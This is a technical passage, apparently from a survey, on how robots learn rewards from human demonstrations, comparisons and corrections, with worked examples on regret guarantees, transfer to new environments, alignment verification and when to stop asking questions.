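| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

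At β = 0.5, a user who is free to choose picks a moderate option 90% of the time, compared with 55% at β = 2.5. A comparison on one issue gives at most 1/N bits, here 0.5, because half of the candidates would answer at random.

The last column allows comparisons between extreme options on different issues, which Ghosal and colleagues leave out. They argue that the restriction hardly matters, because the best comparison is at least as informative as the ones they consider. That is enough to prove that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations at low β, but not to find the β above which demonstrations are more informative. Here, allowing all comparisons raises that threshold from about 1.4 to just above 2. Demonstrations are still more informative at high β, because a demonstration by a nearly error-free user gives almost 2 bits here, while a comparison can never give more than 1,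 as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out. With a single issue, the robot cannot ask about the wrong one, and comparisons are more informative at every β.

Designers cannot assume that the switching value will be the same in other systems. Doubling all the rewards, for example, would halve it. Users may also be less reliable at one type of feedback than another. In Ghosal and colleagues' study with seven people, the controls were deliberately designed to make demonstrations hard to give, while the participants answered comparisons almost perfectly.

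Given these results, comparisons can be the better choice from the start when a demonstrator is unreliable enough. This is an exception to the common rule of thumb, which is to begin with demonstrations and refine with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found that order the most informative in their simulations, and it fits Larian and colleagues' results for error-free users.

### When more information does not lower regret

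Error-free feedback never raises the minimax regret, but it doesn't always lower it. If one policy is optimal for every reward in the consistent set, the minimax regret is already zero, however large the set, and more feedback can't lower it. This is true of C after the user has demonstrated it.

If one consistent set lies inside another, its minimax loss is at least as low for every possible use. This follows from Lazzati and Metelli's definition of uninformativeness. The result that comparisons leave a subset of what other types leave therefore means that their minimax regret is at least as low, though it may be equal. A smaller volume alone does not ensure this. Two random comparisons leave the delivery robot with a narrower range on average than a demonstration of C. But if they happen to be "A over B" and "C over B", the robot cannot guarantee a regret below 0.283 without randomising,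 whereas after the demonstration it can guarantee zero.

Researchers have used at least four measures of what feedback achieves, and a small value means something different for each.

| Measure | What it describes | What a small value guarantees about regret |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | The share of all weights that remain consistent | Nothing in general, with three or more features |
| Uncertainty angle | How far consistent weights can be from the central direction | Low regret on any task of limited size |
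| Entropy | How spread out the posterior is | Nothing about improbable weights |
| Minimax regret | The smallest loss that the system can guarantee | Low regret for one particular use |

With two features, the consistent set is a wedge, so volume and angle always rank feedback the same way. Larian and colleagues' budget sweep uses two features, so it cannot show how the measures differ. With three features, suppose some feedback leaves a strip of directions 90° long and 0.2° wide, and other feedback leaves a circular cone with a half-angle of 5°. The strip has less than a quarter of the cone's volume, but its uncertainty angle is about 45°. Besbes and colleagues' theorem bounds regret on a new task at about 0.71 for the strip and 0.09 for the cone. The set's diameter, the largest distance between two consistent weight vectors, is also larger for the strip.

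Volume and entropy can rank queries differently when answers are noisy. Some methods choose queries by the posterior volume they remove, calculated before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. If a robot asks the user to compare a trajectory with itself, each answer has a probability of one half under every w. Either answer therefore appears to remove half of the volume, but rescaling restores the original posterior exactly. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* warns that volume-based methods can select such queries, and proves that these queries have the lowest possible information gain. In the simulations of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume.

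Entropy can fall without affecting regret. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a state that every plausibly optimal policy visits equally often. Learning that state's reward lowers the entropy but does not help choose between the policies. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, likewise object that a robot using the usual information gain tries to identify every parameter, even when many parameters lead to the same behaviour. They measure only information that matters for the intended use, such as how the user would rank the available behaviours.

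A small gain in information can also matter a great deal. The policy described earlier has no regret under 97% of the posterior and a regret of 100 under the other 3%. An answer that settles which case is true gains only 0.19 bits, but lets the robot avoid the regret of 100. An answer that settles which of two equally likely hypotheses about the user is true gains a full bit, but doesn't reduce regret if both call for the same behaviour.

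Larian and colleagues' second set of experiments suggests that this matters when choosing a feedback type. They used gridworlds where touching lava carried a far larger penalty than anything else. When they sampled queries at random, stops led to lower regret than comparisons in layouts the learner had not seen, even though a stop usually constrains the weights less. The stops clustered just before the robot would have entered the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. The budget sweep used a different gridworld, so these results don't directly test how volume relates to regret on the same feedback. They do show that a designer should ask which features could cause large losses and whether the feedback is likely to involve them.

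When users make mistakes, an informative question can weaken a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the delivery robot's designer believes there is a 97% probability that the user is at 30° and a 3% probability that the user is at 80°. C is the best behaviour at 30° and has a regret of 0.174 at 80°. C's 95% value at risk is zero because the 80° case has a probability below 5%. The robot then asks the user to compare A with B, with β equal to 5.

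| | Probability of this answer | Probability of 80° afterwards | Entropy (bits) | 95% value at risk of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | | 3% | 0.19 | 0 |
| "A over B" | 83.6% | 0.06% | 0.01 | 0 |
| "B over A" | 16.4% | 18% | 0.68 | 0.174 |

The question is informative, since the expected entropy falls from 0.19 to 0.12 bits. But the surprising answer, "B over A", raises the entropy to 0.68 bits and the value at risk to 0.174. Switching from C to A or B does not help, since their values at risk are then 0.811 and 0.456. The worst-case regret of C over the two candidates was already 0.174 before the answer. The earlier guarantee was lower only because it excluded one candidate as too improbable, and the answer made that candidate probable enough to count.

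In this example, the value at risk also rises on average over the two answers, from 0 to 0.028. The conditional value at risk cannot rise on average if the prior and choice model are right. It is the minimum of several quantities, each an average over the posterior, and the expected minimum after an answer cannot exceed the minimum before it. Here the conditional value at risk, which is the average over C's worst 5% of cases, falls on average from 0.104 to 0.030, though it also rises after the surprising answer, to 0.174. A designer who judges questions by their expected effect on the value at risk could reject this question, even though it exposes a risk that the original value at risk left out.

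## Why a guarantee may not carry over to a new environment

A designer chooses where to collect feedback as well as which type, and people can react only to behaviour that the environment allows. If every route through a building is equally noisy, no demonstration, comparison or stop in that building can show how much the user minds noise. The consistent set therefore includes users who love quiet and users who don't care about it. A policy that is safe for all of them in that building may be a bad choice for some of them in another.

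### What one environment cannot show

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two environments, M₁ and M₂, have the same features and the same true weights w. Let V₁ be the span of the difference vectors ΔΦ between trajectories possible in M₁ (all the vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them), and let V₂ be the same for M₂. If V₂ contains a vector outside V₁, then some wrong weights fit all the feedback possible in M₁ but conflict with feedback available in M₂.

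The proof constructs such weights.

1. Take a vector in V₂ that is not in V₁ and subtract its projection onto V₁. The remainder, u, is at right angles to every difference vector in M₁.
2. For any number ε, (w + εu)·ΔΦ = w·ΔΦ for every ΔΦ in M₁. The weights w + εu therefore rank all the trajectories in M₁ exactly as w does.
3. In M₂, some difference vector ΔΦ′ has w·ΔΦ′ ≥ 0 and u·ΔΦ′ < 0, if necessary after reversing the sign of u.
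4. Any ε above w·ΔΦ′ / |u·ΔΦ′| makes (w + εu)·ΔΦ′ negative, which reverses the user's preference.

For example, suppose the delivery robot's behaviours have a third feature, quietness, and the user's true weights on speed, care and quietness are (0.667, 0.333, 0.667). The robot learns in a warehouse, where everything it does is equally quiet, and then moves to a hospital at night. The last column gives the values for a user who does not care about quietness.

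| Place | Behaviour | Features (speed, care, quiet) | True value | Value without quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | A | (1, 0, 0.5) | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Warehouse | B | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Warehouse | C | (0.7, 0.7, 0.5) | 1.033 | 0.700 |
| Hospital | D: fast and loud | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Hospital | E: slow and quiet | (0.4, 0.5, 1) | 1.100 | 0.433 |

In the warehouse, the gaps between behaviours are the same in both columns. In the hospital, the true user prefers E by 0.267, while the other user prefers D. Here u is (0, 0, −1), and the preference reverses once the weight on quietness falls below 0.4. A learner that picks the shortest weight vector that fits the warehouse feedback will set the weight on quietness to zero, because no constraint involves it, and will then choose D.

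Noisy answers don't solve the problem, because the probability of each choice in the warehouse also depends only on w·ΔΦ. A designer who fixes the length of w at 1 and knows that β is 10 can infer the missing weight from the error rate. But a user with β = 7.45 and no interest in quiet would give each answer with the same probability, so the inference depends entirely on the assumed β.

If the designer knows the new environment, they can calculate how much regret the gap in the evidence could cause. Lazzati and Metelli treat planning under new transition probabilities as one more use of a learned reward, with its own worst-case loss over the consistent set. Suppose the designer knows that no weight is negative. Before any feedback, E is the minimax choice in the hospital, with a worst-case regret of 0.60. All possible comparisons in the warehouse together bring the minimax regret there to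 zero, but lower the hospital's only to 0.55. A single answer in the hospital, "E over D", brings the hospital's to zero. If quietness could have a negative weight, both u and −u would fit the warehouse feedback, and the sin α bound for arbitrary new tasks would remain trivial.

A reversed preference makes the user worse off only if it changes which behaviour the robot chooses. It might not change the choice if both trajectories are far from the best, or if they have different starting points, so the robot never has to choose between them.

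A guarantee can fail to transfer even with a full span. With only the original two features, behaviours A, B and C differ in every direction, but error-free comparisons among them still leave every angle from 23.2° to 45° possible. Given a new choice between (0.7, 0) and (0, 1), a user at 30° would take the first and a user at 40° would take the second.

Larian and colleagues show how much the layout alone can matter. For each of 200 random grids with two rows, three columns and two types of cell, they calculated the weights consistent with all optimal demonstrations. The range of possible weights was a thin wedge for some grids and much larger for others. In one pair of grids, every reward consistent with the first also fits the second, but some rewards that fit the second don't fit the first. Teaching in the first grid is therefore enough for both, but a learner taught only in the second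 can make mistakes in the first.

### When the same action has different consequences

Skalse and colleagues study the same problem without assuming a short list of features. They let the reward be any function of the current state, the action and the next state. This is like giving every possible step its own feature, so a step that never happens in training can have any reward. Shared features allow more transfer, because a robot that has learned about lava in one place can apply what it learned to lava elsewhere.

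They work out which changes to the reward would remain undetectable even with unlimited data from one environment and a known β.

| Feedback | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of a noisy demonstrator | Potential shaping, and redistribution among next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same h at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
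| Error-free choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same, and the scale |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |

Potential shaping is harmless in a new environment with the same discount factor, because it never changes the best policy. Redistribution among next states is more dangerous. It raises the reward for one outcome of an action and lowers the reward for another, while keeping the action's average reward the same.

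Suppose a robot falls 10% of the time when it crosses a wet floor. The user values staying upright at 1 and a fall at −4, so crossing is worth 0.5 on average. A wrong reward of 0 for staying upright and 5 for a fall has the same average. If a detour is worth 0.25, the robot should cross under either reward, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. In a new building, where the robot falls 20% of the time, crossing is worth 0 to the user but 1 under the wrong reward. A robot that has learned the wrong reward will keep crossing, which each time leaves the user 0.25 worse off on average than the detour would.

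Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any change in an action's outcome probabilities. For any average value we choose, some reward fits the old environment perfectly but gives the action that value in the new one. The proof uses two linear equations, one fixing the action's old average and one its new average. They always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The result covers any feedback that can be calculated from the long-run values of actions, including demonstrations, but not comparisons of recorded outcomes. In the wet-floor example, a user who compares a recorded fall with a safe crossing immediately rules out the wrong reward.

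This strong result holds only if the reward can vary with the next state. Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution becomes impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action, as it does with features φ(s, a). Demonstrations can still mislead, however, because one can add γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to such a reward, where the average E uses the old environment's transition probabilities. The new reward still depends only on the state and action, and it leaves the demonstrator's behaviour in the old environment unchanged. This reward may favour different behaviour under new transition probabilities, unless the choice of features rules it out.

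### A robot arm in four scenes

A reward that works in training can be consistent with other rewards that are dangerous in a new environment. When Jeon and colleagues studied a robot arm, the designer's proxy reward worked in both training scenes, but some of the other weights that fitted it failed in the two test scenes.

Some of the failing candidates moved the arm too close to the person, and another took an inefficient path to stay near the table. The user improved a trajectory that was inefficient and close to the table. This ruled out the candidates that would sacrifice a lot of efficiency to stay near the table, which eliminated the inefficient path in one test scene. In the comparison, the user chose the trajectory that prioritized efficiency over distance to the table, which ruled out the remaining failing candidates.

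The designer only needed to rule out weights that would produce bad behavior in the scenes of interest, not find the exact weights. But the result covers just those four scenes. More than one candidate remained, and they might produce different behavior in a fifth scene. The check also used a finite grid of weights and a planner that finds only locally optimal trajectories.

### Choosing environments as well as feedback

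In the robot-arm study, the extra feedback was enough because it addressed trade-offs that the training scenes had left unresolved. Larian and colleagues propose a systematic way to find such feedback, called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching. It assumes a teacher who knows the true weights w and how every training environment works, but not which environments the robot will encounter later. The teacher tries to use as few environments as possible, then as few pieces of feedback as possible.

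1. For each training environment, list the available feedback and the constraints w·ΔΦ ≥ 0 that each piece would give. Combine the lists and delete duplicates.
2. Pick the environment that offers the most constraints not yet covered. Repeat until the chosen environments together offer every constraint on the list.
3. Within those environments, pick the piece of feedback that supplies the most constraints not yet covered. Repeat until the feedback supplies them all.
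4. Give the feedback to the learner, which fits a reward and plans with it.

In the delivery example, there are three constraints from the warehouse and one from the hospital. The teacher picks the warehouse, then the hospital, and would skip a third building where the robot could only do A or B. A demonstration of C in the warehouse covers two constraints, and the comparisons "A over B" and "E over D" cover the other two.

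Finding the smallest collection that covers a list of constraints is a hard problem known as set cover. The greedy rule is fast, and for n constraints it picks at most about 1 + ln n times as many items as necessary. This limit applies to each stage separately.

Larian and colleagues tested the method on 50 grid worlds of 6 × 6 cells and 50 lava mazes. In the mazes, the true weights were −8 for standing on lava, −2 for standing next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. They held out 10 environments of each kind and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same amount of feedback at random from the training environments.

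When the teacher selected the feedback, average regret was zero in the held-out grid worlds for all four feedback types and close to zero in the held-out mazes. Regret was clearly higher in both under uniform teaching. In the mazes, random stops had an advantage over random comparisons, but selection largely removed it because the teacher could pick the few comparisons that involved lava.

The average number of environments used differed less than the regret did.

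| Feedback | Grid worlds, selected | Grid worlds, uniform | Mazes, selected | Mazes, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Larian and colleagues attribute the lower regret largely to the choice of environments. But the baseline picks both environments and feedback at random, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A fairer test of their explanation would combine selected environments with random feedback.

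They also report that the selected feedback covered every constraint on the list, while uniform teaching covered only a small fraction. Some of the missed constraints may have been redundant, because the method deletes duplicates but not constraints that others imply. Full coverage also does not guarantee low regret, because it includes only the constraints that the feedback type can express. Stops cannot express some preferences, and in maps of all 50 mazes, stops chosen by the method still left a mean regret of 0.188, compared with zero for the other three types.

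The method's assumptions limit its use with real people. It assumes that the teacher knows w, but such a teacher could give w directly to the robot, if the robot could accept a reward in that form. It also assumes that the teacher's answers are error-free, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy feedback for later work. A designer who doesn't know w can still use part of the idea, because the span of the difference vectors depends only on the environments. Before collecting any feedback, the designer can check whether the training environments vary every feature that will matter later.

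The results are also averages for one learned reward, not worst-case regret over the consistent set. They rely on the held-out environments coming from the same random process as the training ones. Even if 100 independent held-out layouts had all shown zero regret, the true failure rate could still be just under 3% at 95% confidence. The 10 layouts within each seed share the same true reward and the same teaching, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent layouts. Average regret can also be low even if the robot does great harm in a rare layout.

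### Testing a learned reward

Checking a robot's reward can take far fewer questions than teaching the robot a reward. Brown and colleagues study value alignment verification, in which a tester who knows the true reward checks whether a robot's regret is at most ε from every state. They assume the robot plans perfectly for some fixed reward of its own.

The number of questions a tester needs depends on what the robot can answer. If it can report its reward for individual states, the tester needs at most one report per feature to work out its weights. The tester then checks whether those weights satisfy the inequalities that make the right actions strictly best. If the robot can only state preferences between trajectories, a few well-chosen pairs may be enough. In a small island grid with rewards of 50 for the goal, −1 for each land cell and −50 for water, two questions are enough: whether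 the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more land, and whether it prefers land to water. The answers don't determine how long a detour the robot would take to avoid the water, which could matter on a different island.

If the tester can only watch the robot act, no finite test gives certainty. A robot that picks a wrong action 1% of the time will pass a test of 50 actions about 60% of the time.

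A tester who can build environments can do much better. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to cover all those with the same states and true reward, even if the actions and transition probabilities differ. The proof does not require the reward to be linear in known features.

Suppose the true reward is rescaled so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. In both test environments, the robot can either stay in its current state forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. Suppose also that ε = 1, γ = 0.9 and the current state has a reward of 0.6. The tester sets p to 0.55 in one environment, where the robot should stay, and to 0.65 in the other, where it should gamble. If the robot chooses correctly in both, its own reward for the state, rescaled in the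 same way, must be between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester sets p in the same way for every other state between the best and the worst.

The margin of 0.05 comes from the formula ε(1 − γ)/2. If the robot's reward is wrong by at most this much in every state, the robot can undervalue the best policy and overvalue its own by at most ε/2 each, so its regret is at most ε. This is a worst-case guarantee for environments nobody has seen.

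Brown and colleagues state that the guarantee also covers environments with different discount factors, but the margin must suit the largest of them. With a margin of 0.05 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, regret could reach 10. A robot that gives every state the same reward is indifferent between staying and gambling, so it might pass by luck. The test should therefore require robots to report ties. The tester must also be able to offer a gamble with exact odds in every state, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely in a real building.

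The tester must also know the true reward. If the tester has only a person's preferences, Brown and colleagues ask the person to compare trajectories and build a test from the answers. They built their six-question driving test from a simulated person's answers. In a pilot study with real people's answers, the resulting test was right 72% of the time.

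## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

A designer can fix the guarantee in advance and collect feedback until the robot meets it. The target could be a minimax regret of at most 0.1 or a 95% value at risk of at most 0.1. After each answer, the robot has to decide whether to ask another question and, if so, which one.

### Scoring a question before asking it

C(c) is the part of the consistent set that would remain after answer c, and P(c) is the average of P(c | w) over the current posterior. There are four possible rules for choosing the next question, each with a different aim.

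- To cut the most volume, ask the question with the smallest value of: max over c of Vol(C(c)).
- To gain the most information, ask the one with the largest average, over w and c, of log₂[P(c | w) / P(c)].
- To lower the minimax regret, ask the one with the smallest value of: max over c of MR(C(c)), where MR is the minimax regret over a set.
- To lower the value at risk, ask the one with the smallest average, over c, of the lowest value at risk that any policy achieves after answer c.

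Jeon and colleagues propose using the information rule to choose the type of feedback as well as the question. They add that a designer can account for the burden of each type, such as the time it takes the user.

Even the delivery robot's first question can depend on which rule it uses. Suppose the user never errs and every angle from 0° to 90° is equally likely. Asking about C and B is the mirror image of asking about C and A, so the table leaves it out.

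| Question | Widest range left | Information gain | Minimax regret after the worse answer | Minimax regret, average | 95% value at risk, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 45° | 1 bit | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.255 |
| C or A? | 66.8° | 0.82 bits | 0.300 | 0.223 | 0.192 |

"A or B?" splits the range evenly, so it is the best question by volume and information. It is also the best by minimax regret if the robot prepares for the worse answer, because "C or A?" would leave the minimax regret at 0.30 if the user answered "C over A". But "C or A?" does better on average by both measures of regret, because if the user answers "A over C", A is best at every remaining angle.

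If the robot starts with "A or B?", it always needs a second question, comparing C with the winner, before it can guarantee zero regret. If it starts with "C or A?", it learns less about the weights but needs only one question for 26% of users and two for the rest, or 1.74 on average.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested a robot that chooses between demonstrations and comparisons. They built eight grid worlds of 25 × 25 cells, in which the reward depends on each cell's red, green and blue values. The robot could ask about ten pairs of start and goal cells in each of four worlds, and the other four worlds were for testing. An error-free simulated user answered one question in each of ten rounds. They averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

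The paper's procedure cuts volume, though the paper describes it as maximising information gain. The robot scores a comparison by the size of the larger of the two sets its answers could leave, and a demonstration by the average size of the set it would leave. It then uses whichever type has the lower score. This slightly favours demonstrations, since the worse case is never smaller than the average.

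Demonstrations helped most in the early rounds but soon stopped adding much. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed the set of rewards consistent with the feedback further. Mixing the two led to a smaller set and lower regret than demonstrations alone, and reached that result in fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

The delivery robot shows the same pattern. As the first question, a demonstration leaves a range of 33° on average, while the best comparison leaves 45°. After the user demonstrates C, only comparing A with B narrows the range further.

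One measure was maximum regret in the held-out worlds. To compute it, Jeon and colleagues planned with each reward that was still consistent with the feedback, scored each plan under the true reward, and took the worst result. This measures how badly a robot could do by picking an arbitrary consistent reward. The robot could not report it as a guarantee, because calculating it requires the true reward.

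### Asking where the risk is highest

Scoring every possible answer to every possible question takes a lot of computing, because each answer requires a new posterior. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a shortcut. The robot finds the best policy π for the most probable reward, then asks what to do in the state

s* = the state s with the highest value at risk of V*(s) − V^π(s)

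where V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from s onwards and V^π(s) is the value of following π. The robot updates the posterior and repeats, stopping when the value at risk is below the tolerance in every state.

The risk-based rule avoids some useless questions. In one grid, every route from the rightmost cells crosses a blue cell, so the robot does not need to learn how bad blue is there. Under an older rule, which selects the cells where the right action is most uncertain, the robot asked about those cells twice. Under the risk-based rule, it asked about them once and then asked about a cell next to a yellow one.

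In 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, the risk-based rule lowered regret faster than the older rule or random questions. Brown and colleagues also had the robot show its own behaviour from the riskiest state for a person to mark the good and bad parts. With this type of feedback, a rule based on information gain achieved lower regret per question but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-based rule. The advantage over random questions was modest in these grids, where almost any question is informative. In a grid with barriers, random questioning needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

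The state with the highest risk is not always the best one to ask about. Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which a robot passes through two states in turn. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other −2. In the second, one earns 10 and the other −10. The robot does not know which action is better in either state, and is equally likely to start in either.

With γ = 0.9, the 90% value at risk is 22 from the first state and 20 from the second. The first figure is higher only because it includes the possible mistake in the second state. The shortcut therefore selects the first state for the next question.

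| | Average regret | 90% value at risk over both starts |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 10.5 | 21 |
| After asking about the first state | 9.5 | 19 |
| After asking about the second state | 1 | 2 |

As a fix, Bajgar and colleagues suggest counting only the loss from the robot's next action in each state. That loss could be 4 in the first state and 20 in the second. They still consider the shortcut a strong method, and it roughly matched their own method in one of their two random grid environments.

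Choosing questions by how unpredictable the expert's action is can fail completely. Bajgar and colleagues tested such a rule in a grid with a jail cell that the robot can't leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert picks among them at random. Under this rule, the robot asked about the jail cell in every round and learned nothing.

### Why high regret means there is something to learn

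Bajgar and colleagues prove that their own rule eventually meets its target, a regret of at most ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The proof depends on immediate regret, which is the user's loss if the robot takes its chosen action once in a state and everyone acts optimally afterwards.

1. A policy's total regret is the discounted sum of its immediate regrets along the way. The discount factors add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if total regret is at least ε, some state has an immediate regret of at least (1 − γ)ε.
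2. If the robot has not met the target, total regret exceeds the tolerance with a probability of more than δ. The state responsible may differ from one candidate reward to another, but with S states, at least one of them has a bad action with probability at least δ/S.
3. The robot's policy takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state. With A actions, that action is optimal with probability at least 1/A, so in the state from step 2 it may well be right and may well be badly wrong.
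4. The expert behaves differently in the two cases. If the robot's action is wrong by (1 − γ)ε or more, the expert picks some better action at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often. If it is right, the expert picks no other action more often. Seeing what the expert does is therefore informative.

The expected information is at least

δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

per question. The robot starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about which of its actions are wrong, so dividing that amount by this minimum gives a limit on the expected number of questions.

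For each state and each alternative action, the robot's own action falls into one of three categories: at least as good, worse by less than (1 − γ)ε, or worse by at least that much. The robot asks for a demonstration from whichever starting state should reveal the most about these categories. Under this rule, learning the exact reward of a state that the robot already knows to avoid has no value.

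The limit is far too high to plan with. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion questions. In a grid with 100 states and β = 4, a variant of the rule that weights each state by how often the policy visits it met this target within 50 questions. The unweighted rule, the one the theorem covers, did no better there than the risk-based shortcut. The theorem is useful because it shows that a robot using the unweighted rule cannot get stuck the way the robot in the jail example did.

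### When to stop

A robot that tracks its value at risk can decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) proposes that the robot declare the demonstrations sufficient once a 95%-confidence upper bound on the value at risk falls below a tolerance. The paper defines sufficiency in two ways.

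One measure is normalised regret, (V* − V^π)/(V* − V^random), where V^random is the value of acting at random. A tolerance of 0.3 means the robot may lose at most 30% of what a random policy would lose. This measure does not depend on the units of the reward, but it does depend on the available options. At 30°, the delivery robot's behaviour A has a regret of only 0.090, but its normalised regret is 0.49 because picking randomly among A, B and C loses 0.182.

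The other definition is percentage improvement over a baseline policy, (V^π − V^baseline)/V^baseline, which suits a robot that already has a safe default. It is less robust because adding the same constant to every reward changes the percentage without changing anyone's preferences. For example, a rise from 10 to 11 is 10%, but if both totals are 90 higher, the rise is from 100 to 101, or 1%.

Trinh and colleagues tested normalised regret in two discrete environments (a grid and a driving task) and two continuous ones (a lunar lander and a robot avoiding lava). They compared it with two simpler stopping rules. One stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other when the policy matches a held-out set of demonstrations.

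They scored accuracy by F1, which is 1 if the robot stops exactly when its true regret is within the tolerance, and lower if it stops too early or too late. In the discrete environments, the value-at-risk rule scored close to 1 at every tolerance from 0.1 to 0.5 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The difference in accuracy between these two rules was not statistically significant. Stopping when the policy stopped changing was quick but much less accurate, since a policy can also stay the same because the latest demonstrations were all alike.

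The robot needed about 13% fewer states when it also chose where to ask, using the risk-based shortcut. The stopping rule tolerated some suboptimal demonstrations, but the rate of premature stops rose above 5% when about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Eleven people then taught the robot in the grid and driving tasks, with a tolerance of 0.3. They rated the final policies from 1 to 5.

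| Stopping rule | Grid: states shown | Grid: rating | Driving: states shown | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy settled | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Held-out match | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the increase in ratings was not. The value-at-risk rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations with people than in simulation, perhaps because people chose more informative examples than the simulations' random ones. Ratings do not measure how often regret was within the tolerance, so the study is evidence that the rule is practical, but not that its bound holds for people.

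### Does repeated checking weaken the guarantee?

In classical statistics, testing after every observation and stopping at the first good result makes false positives more common. A robot that checks its bound after every answer seems to do the same.

This problem does not affect the posterior if the prior and choice model are right, because the decision to stop depends only on the answers, which the posterior already takes into account. Suppose a delivery robot can do only A or B, the user is equally likely to be at 30° or 60°, and β is 5. The robot stops when the posterior probability of one angle reaches 95%, which happens once the user has given one answer two more times than the other. That probability is then 97.5%, and the robot picks the wrong behaviour for 2.5% of users, however many times it has checked.

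If the choice model is wrong, checking repeatedly can make the robot wrong more often. Suppose the user's true β is 1 but the robot still assumes 5. If the robot checks only once, after two answers, it is wrongly sure 17% of the time. If it keeps asking until it is sure, it is wrong 32% of the time, because the extra questions give a user who is less reliable than it assumes more chances to produce a misleading run of answers.

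Sampling error is a separate problem. Each check samples new rewards, and each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the true value at risk stays just above the tolerance for ten checks, the chance of at least one false pass can reach 40%. The designer can use more samples, or can allow a smaller chance of error at each check, such as δ/(t(t + 1)) at check t, which adds up to at most δ over any number of checks.

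Another approach is to use a bound that holds at all times at once. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for noisy comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie within an ellipsoid around the most likely weights after every answer, from the first onwards. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the comparisons have covered well. Its squared radius, measured relative to that coverage, grows roughly as

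κ[log(1/δ) + d log(t/d)]

for d features and t rounds. The log t term is the price of unlimited checking. A robot could calculate the largest regret over the ellipsoid after each answer and stop whenever it liked.

This guarantee needs no prior and covers each user individually, though it assumes the exponential choice model. The constant κ measures how little an answer reveals when one option is far better than the other, and it can be enormous. If weights and step features have lengths of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, κ is about 485 million, so a bound calculated this way could take a very long time to become useful.

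### When the learner cannot choose

Sometimes the learner cannot choose the questions. In the online problem that Besbes and colleagues study, a new task arrives in each round, and the learner acts and then sees what an error-free expert would have done. An adversary may pick the tasks. The goal is to keep total regret over T rounds low.

Acting on the central direction of the consistent set gives the best general guarantee for a single new task, so it seems natural to do this in every round. This works well with two features, because the central direction bisects the wedge and every mistake removes at least half of the remaining range. If the uncertainty angle starts at 45° and options are at most 1 apart, total regret is at most sin 45° + sin 22.5° + sin 11.25° + …, or about 1.48.

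With three features, the same policy can fail in every round. Suppose the consistent weights fill half of a circular cone with a half-angle of 45°, cut lengthwise through its axis. The narrowest circular cone containing this half is still the whole cone, so the central direction lies on the flat side. The adversary offers two options whose difference is almost perpendicular to that side, chosen so that the wrong option scores very slightly higher under the central direction.

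If the true weights are at the far edge, 45° away, the user loses about 0.71. The expert's choice then removes only a sliver along the flat side. The new central direction is on the new flat side, so the adversary can do this again. The system therefore learns almost nothing, while total regret grows in proportion to T.

Besbes and colleagues avoid this by enclosing the consistent set in an ellipsoidal cone (one with an elliptical cross-section) and acting on the cone's axis, which is always well inside it. When the system makes a mistake, the expert's choice rules out at least half of the cross-section, and the system fits a new ellipsoidal cone around what remains. An adversary therefore can't cause a large loss without revealing information.

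Repeated updates can make the cone long and thin, which would increase the uncertainty angle. The system therefore skips an update whenever it can tell from the geometry that the round's regret was at most a small ε. With ε = d/T, the skipped rounds add at most d to the total regret.

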